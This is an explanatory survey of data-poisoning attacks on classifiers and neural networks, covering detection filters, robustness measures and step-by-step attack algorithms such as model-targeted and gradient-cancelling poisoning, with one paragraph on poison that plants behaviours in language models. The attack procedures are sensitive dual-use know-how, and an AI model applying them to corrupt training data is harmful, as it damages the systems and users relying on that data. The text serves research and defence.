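These results do not show whether coordinated poison is harder to detect than a test-time perturbation, in which the attacker alters one input to a finished model, because Koh and colleagues did not compare how often each kind of attack is detected. The claim is plausible for filters that score points one at a time using statistics from the mixed data, but much less convincing when the owner looks for groups or has clean data for comparison. Koh and colleagues do consider poisoning harder both to carry out and to defend against. A poisoning attack depends on the whole training set, while a test-time attack depends only on the trained parameters. Adversarial training, a common test-time defence in which the owner trains the model on perturbed inputs, has no counterpart against poisoning.

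The nearest-neighbour example shows one advantage of poisoning the training data over perturbing an input at test time. A perturbed input reaches the trained system alone, and its distance from the clean training data may reveal it. Thirty poisoned points are one another's neighbours, so a filter that checks each point's distance to its nearest neighbours may miss them.

Poison can also change the detector. Statisticians knew about this effect, which they call masking, long before anyone studied poisoning. *High-Breakdown Robust Multivariate Methods* (2008) explains how a group of outliers can shift a dataset's measured average and spread so far that each outlier appears to be an ordinary distance from the average. In a wine-data example from *Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions* (2017), the usual distance measure shows three mild outliers, but a measure built to resist outliers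 shows eight. A single test-time input does not change a detector whose settings were fixed beforehand.

The effects of poisoned points also add up, so each one can be fairly ordinary. *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* (2019) describes points that are all slightly biased in the same direction. Together they shift the average, but the bias is hard to see in a small sample. A test-time attacker has only one input to perturb, and that perturbation alone has to change the model's answer.

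*Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* tested this kind of attack on models that predict a number. The attacker balances damage against closeness to the genuine data, without knowing which defence the owner uses. One artificial example used TRIM, a filter that repeatedly keeps the points the model fits best. TRIM removed several genuine points and none of the poison, which left the model worse than one trained with no filter. On real datasets, most of the defences also made the model worse when the poison stayed closest to the genuine data. Such points did less damage to an undefended model than points placed without that constraint, so the attacker needs more of them to do the same damage.

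The owner of a training set has more time to filter data than a mail service, which has to judge each incoming message quickly. The owner can also discard more data, since a mail service's users will complain if it rejects 5% of their genuine mail. In these experiments the owner routinely discarded 5% of the training data, and could have looked at the suspicious messages before discarding them. The owner may also have information beyond the points themselves, such as when each example arrived. Koh and colleagues cite a 2008 method by Cretu and colleagues that uses arrival times, assuming that an attack will be confined to short periods. For backdoor attacks, *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (2024) describes a method that follows each example's loss during training, compares it with that of a few examples known to be clean, removes examples with unusual losses and retrains.

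Defenders who have time to inspect the data may still fail to stop the poisoning. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes poison for language models that survived 11 defences applied to the data, including one in which another model paraphrased every example. This is only indirect evidence here, because the attack aims to plant chosen behaviours in a model rather than raise a classifier's error.

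A stronger argument against the claim is that coordinated points can be detected as a group. In the 784-feature example, each feature has a standard deviation of 0.36, and genuine points lie about 10 from their class average. If an attacker adds 30 points to a class of 1,000, all 10 from the average in the same direction, each point's distance looks normal and the average moves by 0.29. But the variance along that direction rises from 0.13 to nearly 3, while it stays close to 0.13 in every other direction.

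The attacker cannot avoid this trace entirely. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019) explains that if a share ε of the points moves the average by δ, those points contribute at least δ²/ε to the variance in that direction. Here that is 0.29²/0.03, or about 2.8. The owner can find the direction with the largest variance by a standard calculation. With ten times as many points, the attacker could produce the same shift with about a tenth of the added variance, so the trace is clearest when the attacker adds few points. It is also clearer in this idealised example than in real data, which often have a few directions with naturally large variance.

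The low-rank filter misses this evidence because it scores only what lies outside the main directions. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, instead removed points that lay far along the main direction of the training gradients. They tested this method on Enron with attacks generated by Koh and colleagues' algorithm. With 1% added data, Sever's worst error was 7.34%, compared with 13.43% to 20.48% for the other defences they tried. Koh and colleagues suggested designing an attack specifically against Sever, since attacks made to pass other filters are a weak test of it.

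A model trained only on clean data would also expose the poison. Leaving aside the penalty on large parameters, training can end at a damaged model only if that model, compared with the clean one, lowers the total loss on the poison by at least as much as it raises the total loss on the clean data. If the average clean loss rises by 0.3 and ε = 0.03, the poisoned points must have had an average loss of at least 10 under the clean model. They look well fitted only because the owner judges them with a model they have already changed. An operator who checks inputs at test time may already have a detector built from clean data, but the owner of a poisoned training set needs a trusted sample to build one. Koh and colleagues leave open whether a small sample would be enough, and they warn that an attacker might poison that too.

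Defences against test-time perturbations also have a poor record, and Koh and colleagues cite Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) on circumventing them. Poisoning and test-time attacks may share a method. An attacker finds a perturbation by searching for a realistic input with a high loss under a given model, and the min-max attack repeats the same kind of search for every point it adds. This is one reason Koh and colleagues doubt that a better model of what genuine data look like would stop poisoning. They also point out that with some common distributions, such as the multivariate normal, an attacker can substantially skew the statistics of the data even if the owner knows the true distribution perfectly.

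## Why some datasets resist poisoning

Some classifiers lose little accuracy to the strongest known attacks, even without a filter. In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023), Suya, Zhang and colleagues trained linear classifiers on seven datasets with three poisoned points per 100 clean ones and no filter. The strongest attack raised the test error of a support vector machine (SVM) by 2.4 percentage points on handwritten 1s and 7s, and by 31.9 points on the Enron spam data. Steinhardt and colleagues had found a similar contrast between the digits and the IMDB film reviews. Suya, Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the difference to three properties: how far apart the classes are, how spread out each class is, and how far out an attacker may place a point.

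### The same attacks on seven datasets

The researchers used the influence, KKT and min-max attacks from the previous section and a fourth of their own. The attacker knew the test data, and every added point had to be a possible input. The datasets included digits, emails, the dog and fish images, and Adult, a set of census records labelled by income. Filtered Enron is the Enron data without the 3% of emails nearest the clean classifier's boundary.

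| Dataset | SVM error without poison | Rise in SVM error | Rise in logistic regression error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST 1 or 7 | 1.2% | 2.4 points | 1.8 points |
| MNIST 6 or 9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| Adult | 21.5% | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| MNIST 4 or 9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 5.8 |
| Dogfish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 6.8 |
| Enron | 2.9% | 31.9 | 33.1 |
| Filtered Enron | 0.2% | 33.1 | 33.0 |

A dataset's clean error is a poor guide to its vulnerability to poisoning. Poisoning barely raises the error on Adult, which has the highest clean error, and raises it most on Filtered Enron, which has the lowest.

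On any one dataset, the four attacks mostly did about equally well. They may still not have reached a true limit, because three of them aim at target models that the researchers generated with the same label-flipping method, so those three could all miss the same stronger attacks. Some attacks also did less damage on Enron when they had more points. An optimal attack never gets worse with more points, because the attacker can draw the extra ones from the existing mix of clean and poisoned data, which leaves the best-fitting model unchanged.

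With 3% poison in Dogfish, the error reached 31.8% on the test images but only 6.5% on the clean training images, because the attacker had tuned the poison to a small test set. Suya and colleagues therefore also took the training images into account when they reported the rise in error.

### Comparing the rise in error with the poisoning ratio

Suya and colleagues call an attack effective when it raises the error by more than the poisoning ratio ε, a criterion they take from Koh and colleagues and from Lu and colleagues. By this criterion, the SVM resists poisoning on two of the digit pairs but narrowly fails to on Adult, which they still class as robust.

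Much older theory supports the comparison with ε. In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li (1993) assumed that some rule in the owner's family labels every genuine input correctly and that a share β of all training examples is malicious. They proved that no learner can guarantee an error below β/(1 − β) on every distribution of inputs. More data doesn't help, as Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (1999) note in *Sample efficient strategies for learning in the presence of noise*. An attacker who adds εn points to n clean ones controls a share β = ε/(1 + ε), so the bound β/(1 − β) equals ε.

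The proof constructs two rules that the learner cannot tell apart. A simplified version has two possible inputs, v and u. Both rules label v "+", but Rule A labels u "+" and Rule B labels it "−". Among 100 genuine examples, 97 are v and three are u. If Rule A is true, the attacker adds three copies of u labelled "−", and if Rule B is true, the attacker adds three labelled "+". Either way, the learner receives the same 103 examples: 97 of v, three of u labelled "+" and three of u labelled "−". A classifier that always gives u the same label is therefore wrong on 3% of genuine inputs under one of the two rules. Kearns and Li use four inputs, so that the same confusion arises within each class separately.

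Random label errors are far less harmful than deliberate poisoning. When each label flips independently with the same probability below one half, many efficient algorithms can still learn to any desired accuracy, according to *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025).

If the owner could find the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on the mixed data, the ratio ε would also limit the damage. Suppose the best rule for the clean data misclassifies a fraction e₀ of it. That rule makes at most e₀n + εn mistakes on the mixed data. The owner's chosen rule makes no more than that, so its error on the clean training data is at most e₀ + ε.

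An SVM minimises the hinge loss rather than the number of mistakes, so 30 points at −40 could reverse the answer on all 1,000 clean inputs in the earlier one-parameter example. The rule with the fewest mistakes would have misclassified only the 30 poison points. A rise above ε therefore shows that the attacker has gained something from the loss function or from overfitting, beyond the confusion in Kearns and Li's proof. Owners can't just minimise mistakes instead, because finding the linear rule with the fewest is computationally hard in general. Such a rule might also do much worse on new data when there are more features than examples, as on Enron.

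The limit concerns the worst-case distribution, so it doesn't contradict the small rise in error on 1s and 7s. The proof relies on an input that makes up 3% of the population and that the other examples don't help classify. With real digits, the weights that classify one unusual 7 also classify thousands of ordinary ones, so the attacker can't change the classifier's answers on 3% of the images without affecting its answers on the rest.

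Kearns and Li wrote that their results also hold for randomized rules, but in this example labeling u by a coin toss gives an expected error of only 1.5%, whichever rule is true. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) proved that this halving is possible in general. The best guarantee for a learner with random answers is ½ · β/(1 − β), or ε/2 for added points. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues had shown that no learner can do better, but with a realistic number of examples they could only reach 6/7 of the limit for fixed rules. Blanc's learner looks for label probabilities that keep the error low under every rule that could be true if all but a share β of the examples are genuine. It repeatedly calls a procedure that finds the rule with the fewest mistakes, so it faces the same computational obstacle for linear classifiers.

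Blanc also considers a stronger attacker, who can replace a share η of the examples instead of only adding some. The best guarantee is then 2η for fixed rules and 1.5η for random ones. It falls to η if the learner also has a trustworthy sample of unlabelled inputs.

Measuring resistance by the increase in error in percentage points can hide damage that matters to a classifier's owner. On 6s and 9s, poisoning raised the error from 0.3% to 3.0%. This counts as resistance because the increase is only 2.7 points, but the classifier makes ten times as many mistakes. Suya and colleagues acknowledge that this ratio might matter more than the increase in points in security applications.

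### The number of points a bad model requires

An owner can also measure resistance by the number of points an attacker needs to produce a particular bad model. Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, developed the fourth attack in the comparison for this purpose. The attacker picks a target model θ_t, as in the KKT attack, and then steers the owner's training towards it:

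1. Train a model on the clean data plus the poison chosen so far.
2. Find the permitted point whose loss under this model exceeds its loss under θ_t by the most.
3. Add that point to the poison, and repeat.

Each new point is one that the target fits much better than the current model does, so retraining moves the model towards the target. Suya and colleagues measure the remaining distance by the largest loss difference in step 2. For a convex loss with a suitable penalty, and a target that some training set could produce, they proved that after T points this distance is at most

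(R(T) + S(θ_t) − S(θ_c)) / (γT).

Here S is the total loss on the clean data, θ_c is the clean model and γ is a constant. The regret of the underlying online-learning method, R(T), grows only like log T, so the distance shrinks towards zero. A target with a low loss on the clean data is quicker to reach, which supports Koh and colleagues' way of choosing decoys.

An attacker using the model-targeted attack can stop after any number of points, whereas the KKT attack needs the number of points set in advance. The two attacks did similar damage to SVMs, but the model-targeted attack did much more damage to logistic regression, where the KKT attack has to solve a non-convex problem. With 120 poisoning points on Dogfish and a target error of about 20%, the model-targeted attack raised the error to 19.3%, while the KKT attack left it at 0.5%.

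A second theorem gives a minimum number of points. The poison has to make up for the extra clean loss of θ_t compared with any other model θ, and each point can contribute only so much. Leaving out the penalty terms, the number of poisoned points is at least

(S(θ_t) − S(θ)) / max [ℓ(θ; x, y) − ℓ(θ_t; x, y)],

where the maximum runs over all permitted points. This holds for every θ, so the largest value gives the best bound. In the one-parameter example with 1,000 clean points and poison allowed as far as −40, take θ_t = −0.025 and compare it with θ = 1. The target's clean loss is 1,025 and the competitor's is 0. A point at −40 has a loss of 41 under the competitor and 0 under the target, so the attacker needs at least 1,025/41 = 25 points.

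The table gives both numbers for SVMs, with percentages of the clean training set:

| Dataset | Error reached | Points the attack used | Minimum for that model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST 1 or 7 | 5.4% | 1,737 (13%) | 874 (7%) |
| MNIST 1 or 7 | 9.8% | 5,458 (42%) | 3,850 (30%) |
| Dogfish | 10.2% | 32 (1.8%) | 15 (0.8%) |
| Dogfish | 18.0% | 89 (4.9%) | 45 (2.5%) |

Reaching an error of about 10% required a share of poison more than twenty times as large on the digits as on Dogfish. But the minimum share applies only to the particular model that the attack produced, and another model with the same error may need less poison. In the 2023 experiments, which used better-chosen targets, 10% poison raised the error on 1s and 7s to 8.9%.

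### Separation, spread and reach

The formula for the minimum suggests what makes a dataset resist. The numerator is large when the clean data fit a bad model very poorly, and the denominator is small when the permitted points can't have extreme losses. Suya and colleagues turned these two ideas into quantities that an owner can calculate from the clean model's weights w. They replace each input x by its score w·x and measure:

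- **Separation (Sep):** the distance between the average scores of the two classes.
- **Spread (SD):** the standard deviation of the scores within the classes, from the average of the two class variances weighted by class size.
- **Reach (Size):** the highest score of any permitted point minus the lowest.

Multiplying w by a constant scales Sep, SD and Size but doesn't change the classifier's answers, so only the ratios Sep/SD and Sep/Size are comparable between datasets. A dataset with high values of both should resist poisoning. If w is scaled so that the class averages are 4 apart, the spread (SD) is 0.64 and the reach (Size) is about 17 for 1s and 7s, compared with 3.4 and roughly 400 for Enron.

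Suya and colleagues worked out exactly the strongest possible attack for one-dimensional inputs. They assume that the two classes are equally common and normally distributed, with means γ₁ ≤ γ₂ and the same standard deviation σ. The attacker may place points anywhere from −u to u. The classifier returns the sign of wx + b, where w is either 1 or −1, and is trained with the hinge loss. The theorem also requires u ≥ 1 and |γ₁ + γ₂| ≤ 2(u − 1). Under these conditions, the attacker can achieve the strongest attack by placing points only at −u with the label "+" and at u with the label "−".

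The outcome depends on whether the poison can reverse the classifier's direction. When the classes lie symmetrically around zero, the attacker puts half the poison at each end. Every poisoned point then has a loss of 1 + u under the normal direction and 0 under the reversed one. Training reverses the direction if ε(1 + u) is at least as large as the clean loss that the reversal adds. With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, the test error becomes

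Φ((γ₂ − γ₁) / 2σ).

If reversal is out of reach, the attacker puts all the poison at one end and pushes the boundary sideways by a distance s. The error is then

½Φ((γ₁ − γ₂ + 2s) / 2σ) + ½Φ((γ₁ − γ₂ − 2s) / 2σ).

The hinge loss limits s because each poisoned point pulls on b with the same force, no matter how far away it is. The boundary stops moving once the clean points that violate the margin pull back with a combined force of ε.

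With ε = 0.03, these formulas give the following results:

| Class averages | σ | Clean error | Error with the boundary pushed | Reach u needed for reversal | Error after reversal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 and +1 | 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 53 | 84.1% |
| −1 and +1 | 2 | 30.9% | 30.9% | 45 | 69.1% |
| −3 and +3 | 1 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 132 | 99.9% |

Pushing the boundary adds almost no error in any row, so the danger comes from reversing it. Moving the classes apart more than doubles the reach the attacker needs, and widening them reduces that reach. A real SVM can also shrink its weights and works in hundreds of dimensions, which may be why the error on real datasets rises gradually instead of jumping from almost nothing to near-total failure.

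For other distributions there is only an upper limit. Suya and colleagues took the 2017 bound, the clean loss plus ε times the worst permitted loss, and applied it to the clean model. For the hinge loss this gives

test error ≤ L(θ_c) + ε(1 + Size),

where L(θ_c) is the clean model's average loss. The first term tends to be small when the classes are narrow and far apart, and the second is small when the reach is short. The limit is loose. Even after a search for the model that gives the lowest value, it was 20.1% for 1s and 7s and 34.9% for Dogfish, while the best attacks reached 3.6% and 8.7%. The digits have therefore resisted every attack in the comparison, but nobody has proved that they would resist the best possible one.

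### How well the measures match the damage

Across the seven datasets, the two ratios broadly follow the rise in SVM error. The researchers calculated them using only the test points that the clean model classifies correctly. The last column shows the effect of including the misclassified points too.

| Dataset | Rise in error | Sep/SD | Sep/Size | Sep/SD, all test points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
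| MNIST 1 or 7 | 2.4 points | 6.25 | 0.23 | 5.58 |
| MNIST 6 or 9 | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 | 6.70 |
| Adult | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 | 1.45 |
| MNIST 4 or 9 | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 | 3.71 |
| Dogfish | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 | 4.94 |
| Enron | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 | 1.15 |
| Filtered Enron | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 | 1.18 |

Adult fits the pattern only because its misclassified test points were left out. With all its test points included, its Sep/SD is close to Enron's. Suya and colleagues argue that the correctly classified points are the relevant ones, since only they can become new errors. That is reasonable, but leaving out a fifth of the data, all of it on the wrong side of the boundary, will make the classes look better separated. Logistic regression on Adult is another exception, because its Sep/SD of 4.62 is below the 5.03 for Dogfish, yet its error rose by much less. The table is suggestive evidence at best,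 because it covers so few datasets and two of them are nearly identical.

Changing one dataset deliberately is a better test. For the dataset of 1s and 7s, the researchers let the attacker use pixel values from 0 to c instead of 0 to 1. Real images can't have pixel values above 1, but allowing them extends the attacker's reach without changing the clean data. The attack raised error by 2.4 points at c = 1, 4.9 at c = 3 and 15.6 at c = 10. In another experiment, the researchers replaced the digits farthest from the boundary with copies of those nearest to it. As Sep/SD fell from 6.25 to 4.55, the rise in error grew from 2.4 to 8.1 points. This result is harder to interpret because Sep/Size also fell, from 0.23 to 0.12.

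Reach also helps explain the effect of outlier filters. On Enron, the sphere and slab filters raised Sep/Size from 0.01 to 0.11 but left Sep/SD at 1.18. They reduced the error added by poisoning only from 31.9 to 25.6 percentage points, presumably because the classes were still poorly separated. On 1s and 7s, where the classes were well separated, the same filters reduced the added error from 7.7 percentage points to 1.0 at a poisoning ratio of 10%.

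### Better features

A dataset's owner can improve separation by changing the features. Suya and colleagues trained image networks on CIFAR-10, froze them, and used their outputs as the inputs to a linear classifier that separates trucks from ships. One network was LeNet, a small, early design. The others were copies of the deeper ResNet-18 saved at different stages of training. Each poisoned point had to stay within the range of the clean data on every feature.

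Deeper and longer-trained networks gave higher values of both ratios, and poison did less damage to the classifiers built on them. Each ratio had a correlation of −0.98 with the rise in error. But the networks had been trained on images of trucks and ships, and when the researchers left those two classes out, the correlation was −0.66 for Sep/SD and −0.90 for Sep/Size. The experiment covers only a few networks, and both ratios tend to rise together during training, so it can't show which matters more. The protection also depends on a network trained on clean data, because the attacker in these tests could poison only the training data of the linear classifier on top.

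## Poisoning neural networks

Poisoning a whole neural network requires a harder calculation than poisoning a linear classifier, and early attempts did little damage. When attackers added three images per 100 to the MNIST digits, an attack from 2017 lowered the accuracy of a small convolutional network by 0.1 percentage points, one from 2022 by 1.1 and one from 2023 by 9.6. The 2023 attack lowered accuracy by 5.9 points when the added images had to have valid pixel values.

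### Why the earlier methods fail

The gradient formula used against support vector machines requires that training end at a single best fit and that H, the matrix of second derivatives, have an inverse there. Both conditions can fail even for a network with two weights, a and b. Suppose the network predicts y as abx and has one training example, x = 1 and y = 1. The loss is ½(ab − 1)², which is zero wherever ab = 1. Training ends at a = b = 1 if it starts at a = b = 0.5, and at a = b = −1 if it starts at a = b = −0.5. At either endpoint, all four entries of H are 1, so H has no inverse and the formula cannot be used.

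Those two end points make the same predictions, but two end points of a large network may respond differently to the same poison. The attacker can't tell which end point the owner will reach without knowing the random starting weights and the order of the examples. The network's size is another obstacle, since a network with a million weights has an H with a trillion entries.

The min-max method of 2017 has a different weakness. As in the one-parameter example, its poison can raise the combined loss without causing errors on clean inputs. When Lu and colleagues adapted the method to the convolutional network on MNIST, accuracy rose from 99.13% to 99.55%. The improved version, which steers training towards decoy parameters, lowered accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. Its decoys come from training on flipped labels, which hardly affect these networks.

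### Following the training run backwards

Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, presented the first attack that could target a neural network directly, without a simpler model as a stand-in. Their attack differentiates the training run itself, so it doesn't need a formula for the best fit. Each step of ordinary gradient descent changes the weights w by

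w_{t+1} = w_t − η ∇_w L(w_t; x_c),

where L is the loss on the clean data and the attack point x_c, and η is the step size. The attacker works backwards from the end of training:

1. Calculate v, the slope of the validation loss with respect to the final weights, and set a running total d to zero.
2. Undo one training step to recover the earlier weights.
3. Subtract from d the effect of x_c on that step, which is η times the mixed derivative ∇_x∇_w L times v.
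4. Replace v with v − ηHv, and return to step 2.

At the end, d is the direction in which to move the attack point. The method needs only the product Hv, which software can calculate without building H. Undoing the steps also saves memory, because storing every intermediate state of a network with a million weights over 10,000 steps would take about 40 gigabytes. The reversal works only if the owner's training changes the weights smoothly.

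An attacker can save time by going back only k training steps from the fitted model, but this makes the derivative less accurate. In the earlier one-parameter model, with the added point at x = 1, H was 11 and the true derivative was −0.24. With η = 0.01, k steps recover a share 1 − 0.89^k of that derivative, or 11% after one step, 69% after ten and 99.7% after fifty. With many weights, the directions that the data constrain only weakly take longest to recover, so stopping early also makes the direction of the attacker's gradient slightly wrong.

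The attack had worked on subsets of MNIST with 1,000 training images. Lu and colleagues ran it on the full dataset with 3% poison, where it lowered a fully connected network's accuracy from 98.04% to 97.67% in 239 hours. Against the convolutional network, it took 2,153 hours, or about 90 days, to lower accuracy from 99.13% to 99.02%, because the attack generates its points one at a time and each took more than an hour. In a separate test on 1s and 7s with the proportion of poison fixed at 3%, both this attack and the 2012 attack on support vector machines did less damage as the training set grew, so results from 1,000 images exaggerate the danger to larger training sets.

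### The leader-follower attack

In the 2022 attack of Lu and colleagues, the attacker is the leader and the owner is the follower. The attack alternates between improving the poison and retraining the owner's model a little, and after each round it estimates how the model would respond to a change in the poison. The estimate uses the same product of H⁻¹ and the mixed derivative as the attack on support vector machines. This product, which is approximated with an iterative method, corresponds to tracing the training run back indefinitely.

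The attacker also trains a second network, called a generator, to produce the poison. It takes a real training image and its label and returns an altered image, which keeps the correct label. The attacker first trains the generator to reproduce ordinary images, then adjusts its weights to raise the owner's validation loss. Because one generator produces all the poison, the run time doesn't grow with the number of added points.

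The table gives the results with 3% poison. The researchers trained each victim from scratch on the clean and poisoned data together. ResNet-18 is the deepest network in the table.

| Data | Network | Clean accuracy | Poisoned accuracy | Time to build the poison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | fully connected | 98.04% | 96.54% | 15 hours |
| MNIST | convolutional | 99.13% | 98.02% | 75 hours |
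| CIFAR-10 | convolutional | 69.44% | 65.15% | 42 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 94.95% | 89.41% | 162 hours |

To make the CIFAR-10 runs feasible, the researchers split the data into eight parts and ran the attack on each part on its own graphics processor.

This attack added fewer percentage points of error on MNIST than on CIFAR-10, and Lu and colleagues suggest that MNIST is harder to poison. But the proportional increase in error was largest on MNIST. The convolutional network's error there rose from 0.87% to 1.98%, a factor of 2.3, while ResNet-18's error on CIFAR-10 rose from 5.05% to 10.59%, a factor of 2.1. The convolutional network on CIFAR-10, which already misclassified nearly a third of the images, made only 14% more mistakes. The tests did not include ResNet-18 on MNIST, so they cannot fully separate the effect of the dataset from that of the network.

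The poisoned images used against the neural networks looked much like the originals, although the attack sets no explicit limit on how far an image may change. The generator's early training on ordinary images produces this resemblance. Without that training, the images looked wrong and the attack lowered the convolutional network's accuracy by 0.41 points instead of 1.11.

Several of these results suggest that the search stopped well short of the best attack. The early training only changes where the search begins, and a thorough search would depend less on its starting point. Taking 20 attacker steps for each owner step, instead of one attacker step for every 20 owner steps, increased the damage to the fully connected network from 1.50 to 1.71 points but took ten times as much computation.

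### Choosing a bad network first

*Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023) began by comparing poisoning with direct changes to a network's weights. An attacker who could overwrite the weights, with a total change half their original size, could lower the convolutional network's accuracy on MNIST by 24.8 points. The leader-follower poison had changed the weights by 74% of their original size but lowered accuracy by only 1.1 points. Poison could evidently change the weights substantially, but this attack had not moved them in a damaging direction.

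Their attack, gradient cancelling, therefore chooses the damaging direction first:

1. Train the network on clean data, then change its weights directly to make it perform badly. This is the target model.
2. Calculate g, the average gradient of the clean data's loss at the target.
3. Copy εn random training images with their correct labels.
4. Adjust the pixels of the copies so that their gradients cancel g as nearly as possible.
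5. Add the altered images to the clean data and retrain from scratch.

Koh and colleagues' KKT attack uses the same cancellation condition for linear models. The condition makes the target a stationary point, where the training loss has zero slope. If the loss is convex, this guarantees that the target is a best fit, but a network has many stationary points, and retraining might end at a different one. In return, the attack is much faster, because steps 2 to 4 involve no retraining.

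### How much poison a chosen model requires

The 2023 work also gives a minimum poisoning ratio for each target. The derivation is simplest for a linear classifier with two classes and the logistic loss. Write x̃ for an input multiplied by its label, +1 or −1, and t = w·x̃ for its margin under the target weights w. The loss is log(1 + e^(−t)), and its gradient is −x̃/(1 + e^t). Training can stop at w only if

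g + ε g_p = 0,

where g_p is the average gradient of the poisoned points. Taking the dot product of both sides with w gives

w·g = ε × the average of t/(1 + e^t) over the poisoned points.

The right-hand side measures how strongly the poison pushes the weights to grow in the direction of w. A point on the boundary has t = 0 and contributes nothing. The contribution grows as t increases, then fades, because a point that the model already fits well has almost no effect on training. It peaks at about 0.278, when t is about 1.28. No choice of points can exceed that value, so the attacker needs

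ε ≥ τ = w·g / 0.278 ≈ 3.6 w·g.

If w·g is negative, τ is zero and any share of poison is enough. When the inputs have no limits, a share of at least τ is also sufficient, because the attacker can place all the poison along the direction of g, at a distance that makes the two sides equal. Regression with a squared loss has no such threshold, because the pull of a distant point grows without limit.

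In the one-parameter classifier, with clean inputs at −1 and +1, any negative θ gets every clean input wrong, which the threshold does not take into account. The last column applies the same condition to an owner who accepts only inputs between −1 and +1.

| Target θ | Threshold τ | Position of "+" poison at the threshold | Ratio needed with inputs between −1 and +1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 2.63 | −1.28 | 2.72 |
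| −0.1 | 0.19 | −12.8 | 1.11 |
| −0.01 | 0.018 | −128 | 1.01 |

All three targets make the same mistakes, but the threshold falls from 263% to 1.8% as θ approaches zero, because a model that makes its mistakes with less confidence is easier to reach. When the inputs have limits, however, the attacker must always add more points than the owner has. The threshold is the minimum for a given target, but an attacker limited to valid inputs may need far more points.

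For more than two classes, the argument gives only a necessary condition, with a larger constant in place of 0.278. With ten classes, the guaranteed minimum is about a quarter of the two-class figure. Lu and colleagues still report the two-class figure because it predicted their results better. In a neural network, the same condition applies to the last layer, and the gradients of all earlier layers must also cancel, so the true requirement may be higher.

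### Results of gradient cancelling

The researchers tested the attack on the same MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks and on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs. They retrained every victim network from scratch. They ran the search for 1,000 rounds in each experiment but did not report how many hours it took.

| Data and network | Clean accuracy | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 | Target model | τ (two-class) |
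| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, fully connected | 98.04% | 91.94% | 88.27% | 85.99% | 78.01% | 2.48 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 99.13% | 89.58% | 79.03% | 75.33% | 74.35% | 0.98 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.95% | 81.22% | 78.55% | 76.62% | 73.26% | 1.29 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-34 | 66.65% | 53.43% | 50.54% | 46.50% | 41.88% | 1.08 |

At 3%, the poison is far below the threshold τ in every row, but on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet the attack still does much of the damage that the target model would do. An owner can't treat τ as a safe level of poison, because it applies only to reaching one particular model exactly, and retraining can end at a different model that is nearly as bad.

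When the budget did match τ, the retrained ResNet-18 lost 20.0 points, close to the target's 21.7. Retraining from scratch thus produced a network that did about as badly as the one the attacker had chosen, even though training could have ended at many different networks. The researchers used the same random seed for every attack they compared, so the result doesn't show how much the damage would vary with other seeds.

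The ranking of the datasets by accuracy lost also depends on the poisoning budget. At 3%, gradient cancelling lowered accuracy by 9.6 points for the convolutional network on MNIST and by 13.7 points for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. At 10%, the losses were 20.1 points on MNIST and 16.4 on CIFAR-10.

These figures come from images whose pixels could take any value, including impossible ones that an owner could easily reject. Lu and colleagues repeated the MNIST experiments with the poison clipped to the range of the clean images. At a poisoning ratio of 3%, the loss of accuracy fell from 9.55 to 5.87 points for the convolutional network and from 6.10 to 3.25 for the fully connected one, though both losses still exceed the poisoning ratio. Sever, a gradient-based filter, further reduced the convolutional network's loss under the clipped attack to 4.36 points. The paper gives no clipped results for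 CIFAR-10 or TinyImageNet, so ResNet-18's loss of 13.7 points may overstate what an attacker could do with valid photographs.

Choosing a different target can make the attack stronger. When the researchers halved all the target's weights, which lowers its threshold, the unclipped attack at 3% raised the convolutional network's error by 12.0 points instead of 9.6.

### Classifiers built on pre-trained features

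Developers with little labelled data often take a network that someone else has trained and fit only a linear layer on top. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) examines whether an attacker can poison that last step when the network is trustworthy and frozen. The linear layer has a convex loss, so the attacker no longer has to deal with the many solutions that training a whole network can reach. But the attacker still has to submit images, and the network that turns them into features is as complicated as before.

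The experiments used two frozen networks, one trained on CIFAR-10 without labels and the other on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. In both cases, the owner then fitted the linear layer to labelled CIFAR-10 images. The table gives test accuracy after retraining that layer with 3% poison.

| Attack | ResNet-18, trained on CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
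| none | 89.71% | 93.03% |
| poison inserted directly as features | 53.10% | 50.01% |
| gradient cancelling, any pixel values | 60.17% | 53.68% |
| gradient cancelling, images kept close to real ones | 87.21% | 88.63% |
| feature matching | 83.41% | 71.50% |

The second row shows that 3% poison is enough to ruin the linear layer if the attacker can produce the right features. It isn't a realistic attack, because an outsider can't insert features. An attacker who can set pixels to any value comes close to that result, but the images are meaningless noise, with values about 100 times larger than normal for the first network and 290 times for the second. Keeping the images close to real ones removes most of the damage.

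In feature matching, the attacker picks a bad linear layer, calculates the poisoned features that would produce it, and then searches for ordinary-looking images with similar features. The attacker starts each search from the training image whose features are closest to the poisoned ones. Against the first network, this increased the damage of the constrained attack from 2.5 to 6.3 points while keeping pixel values roughly in the normal range.

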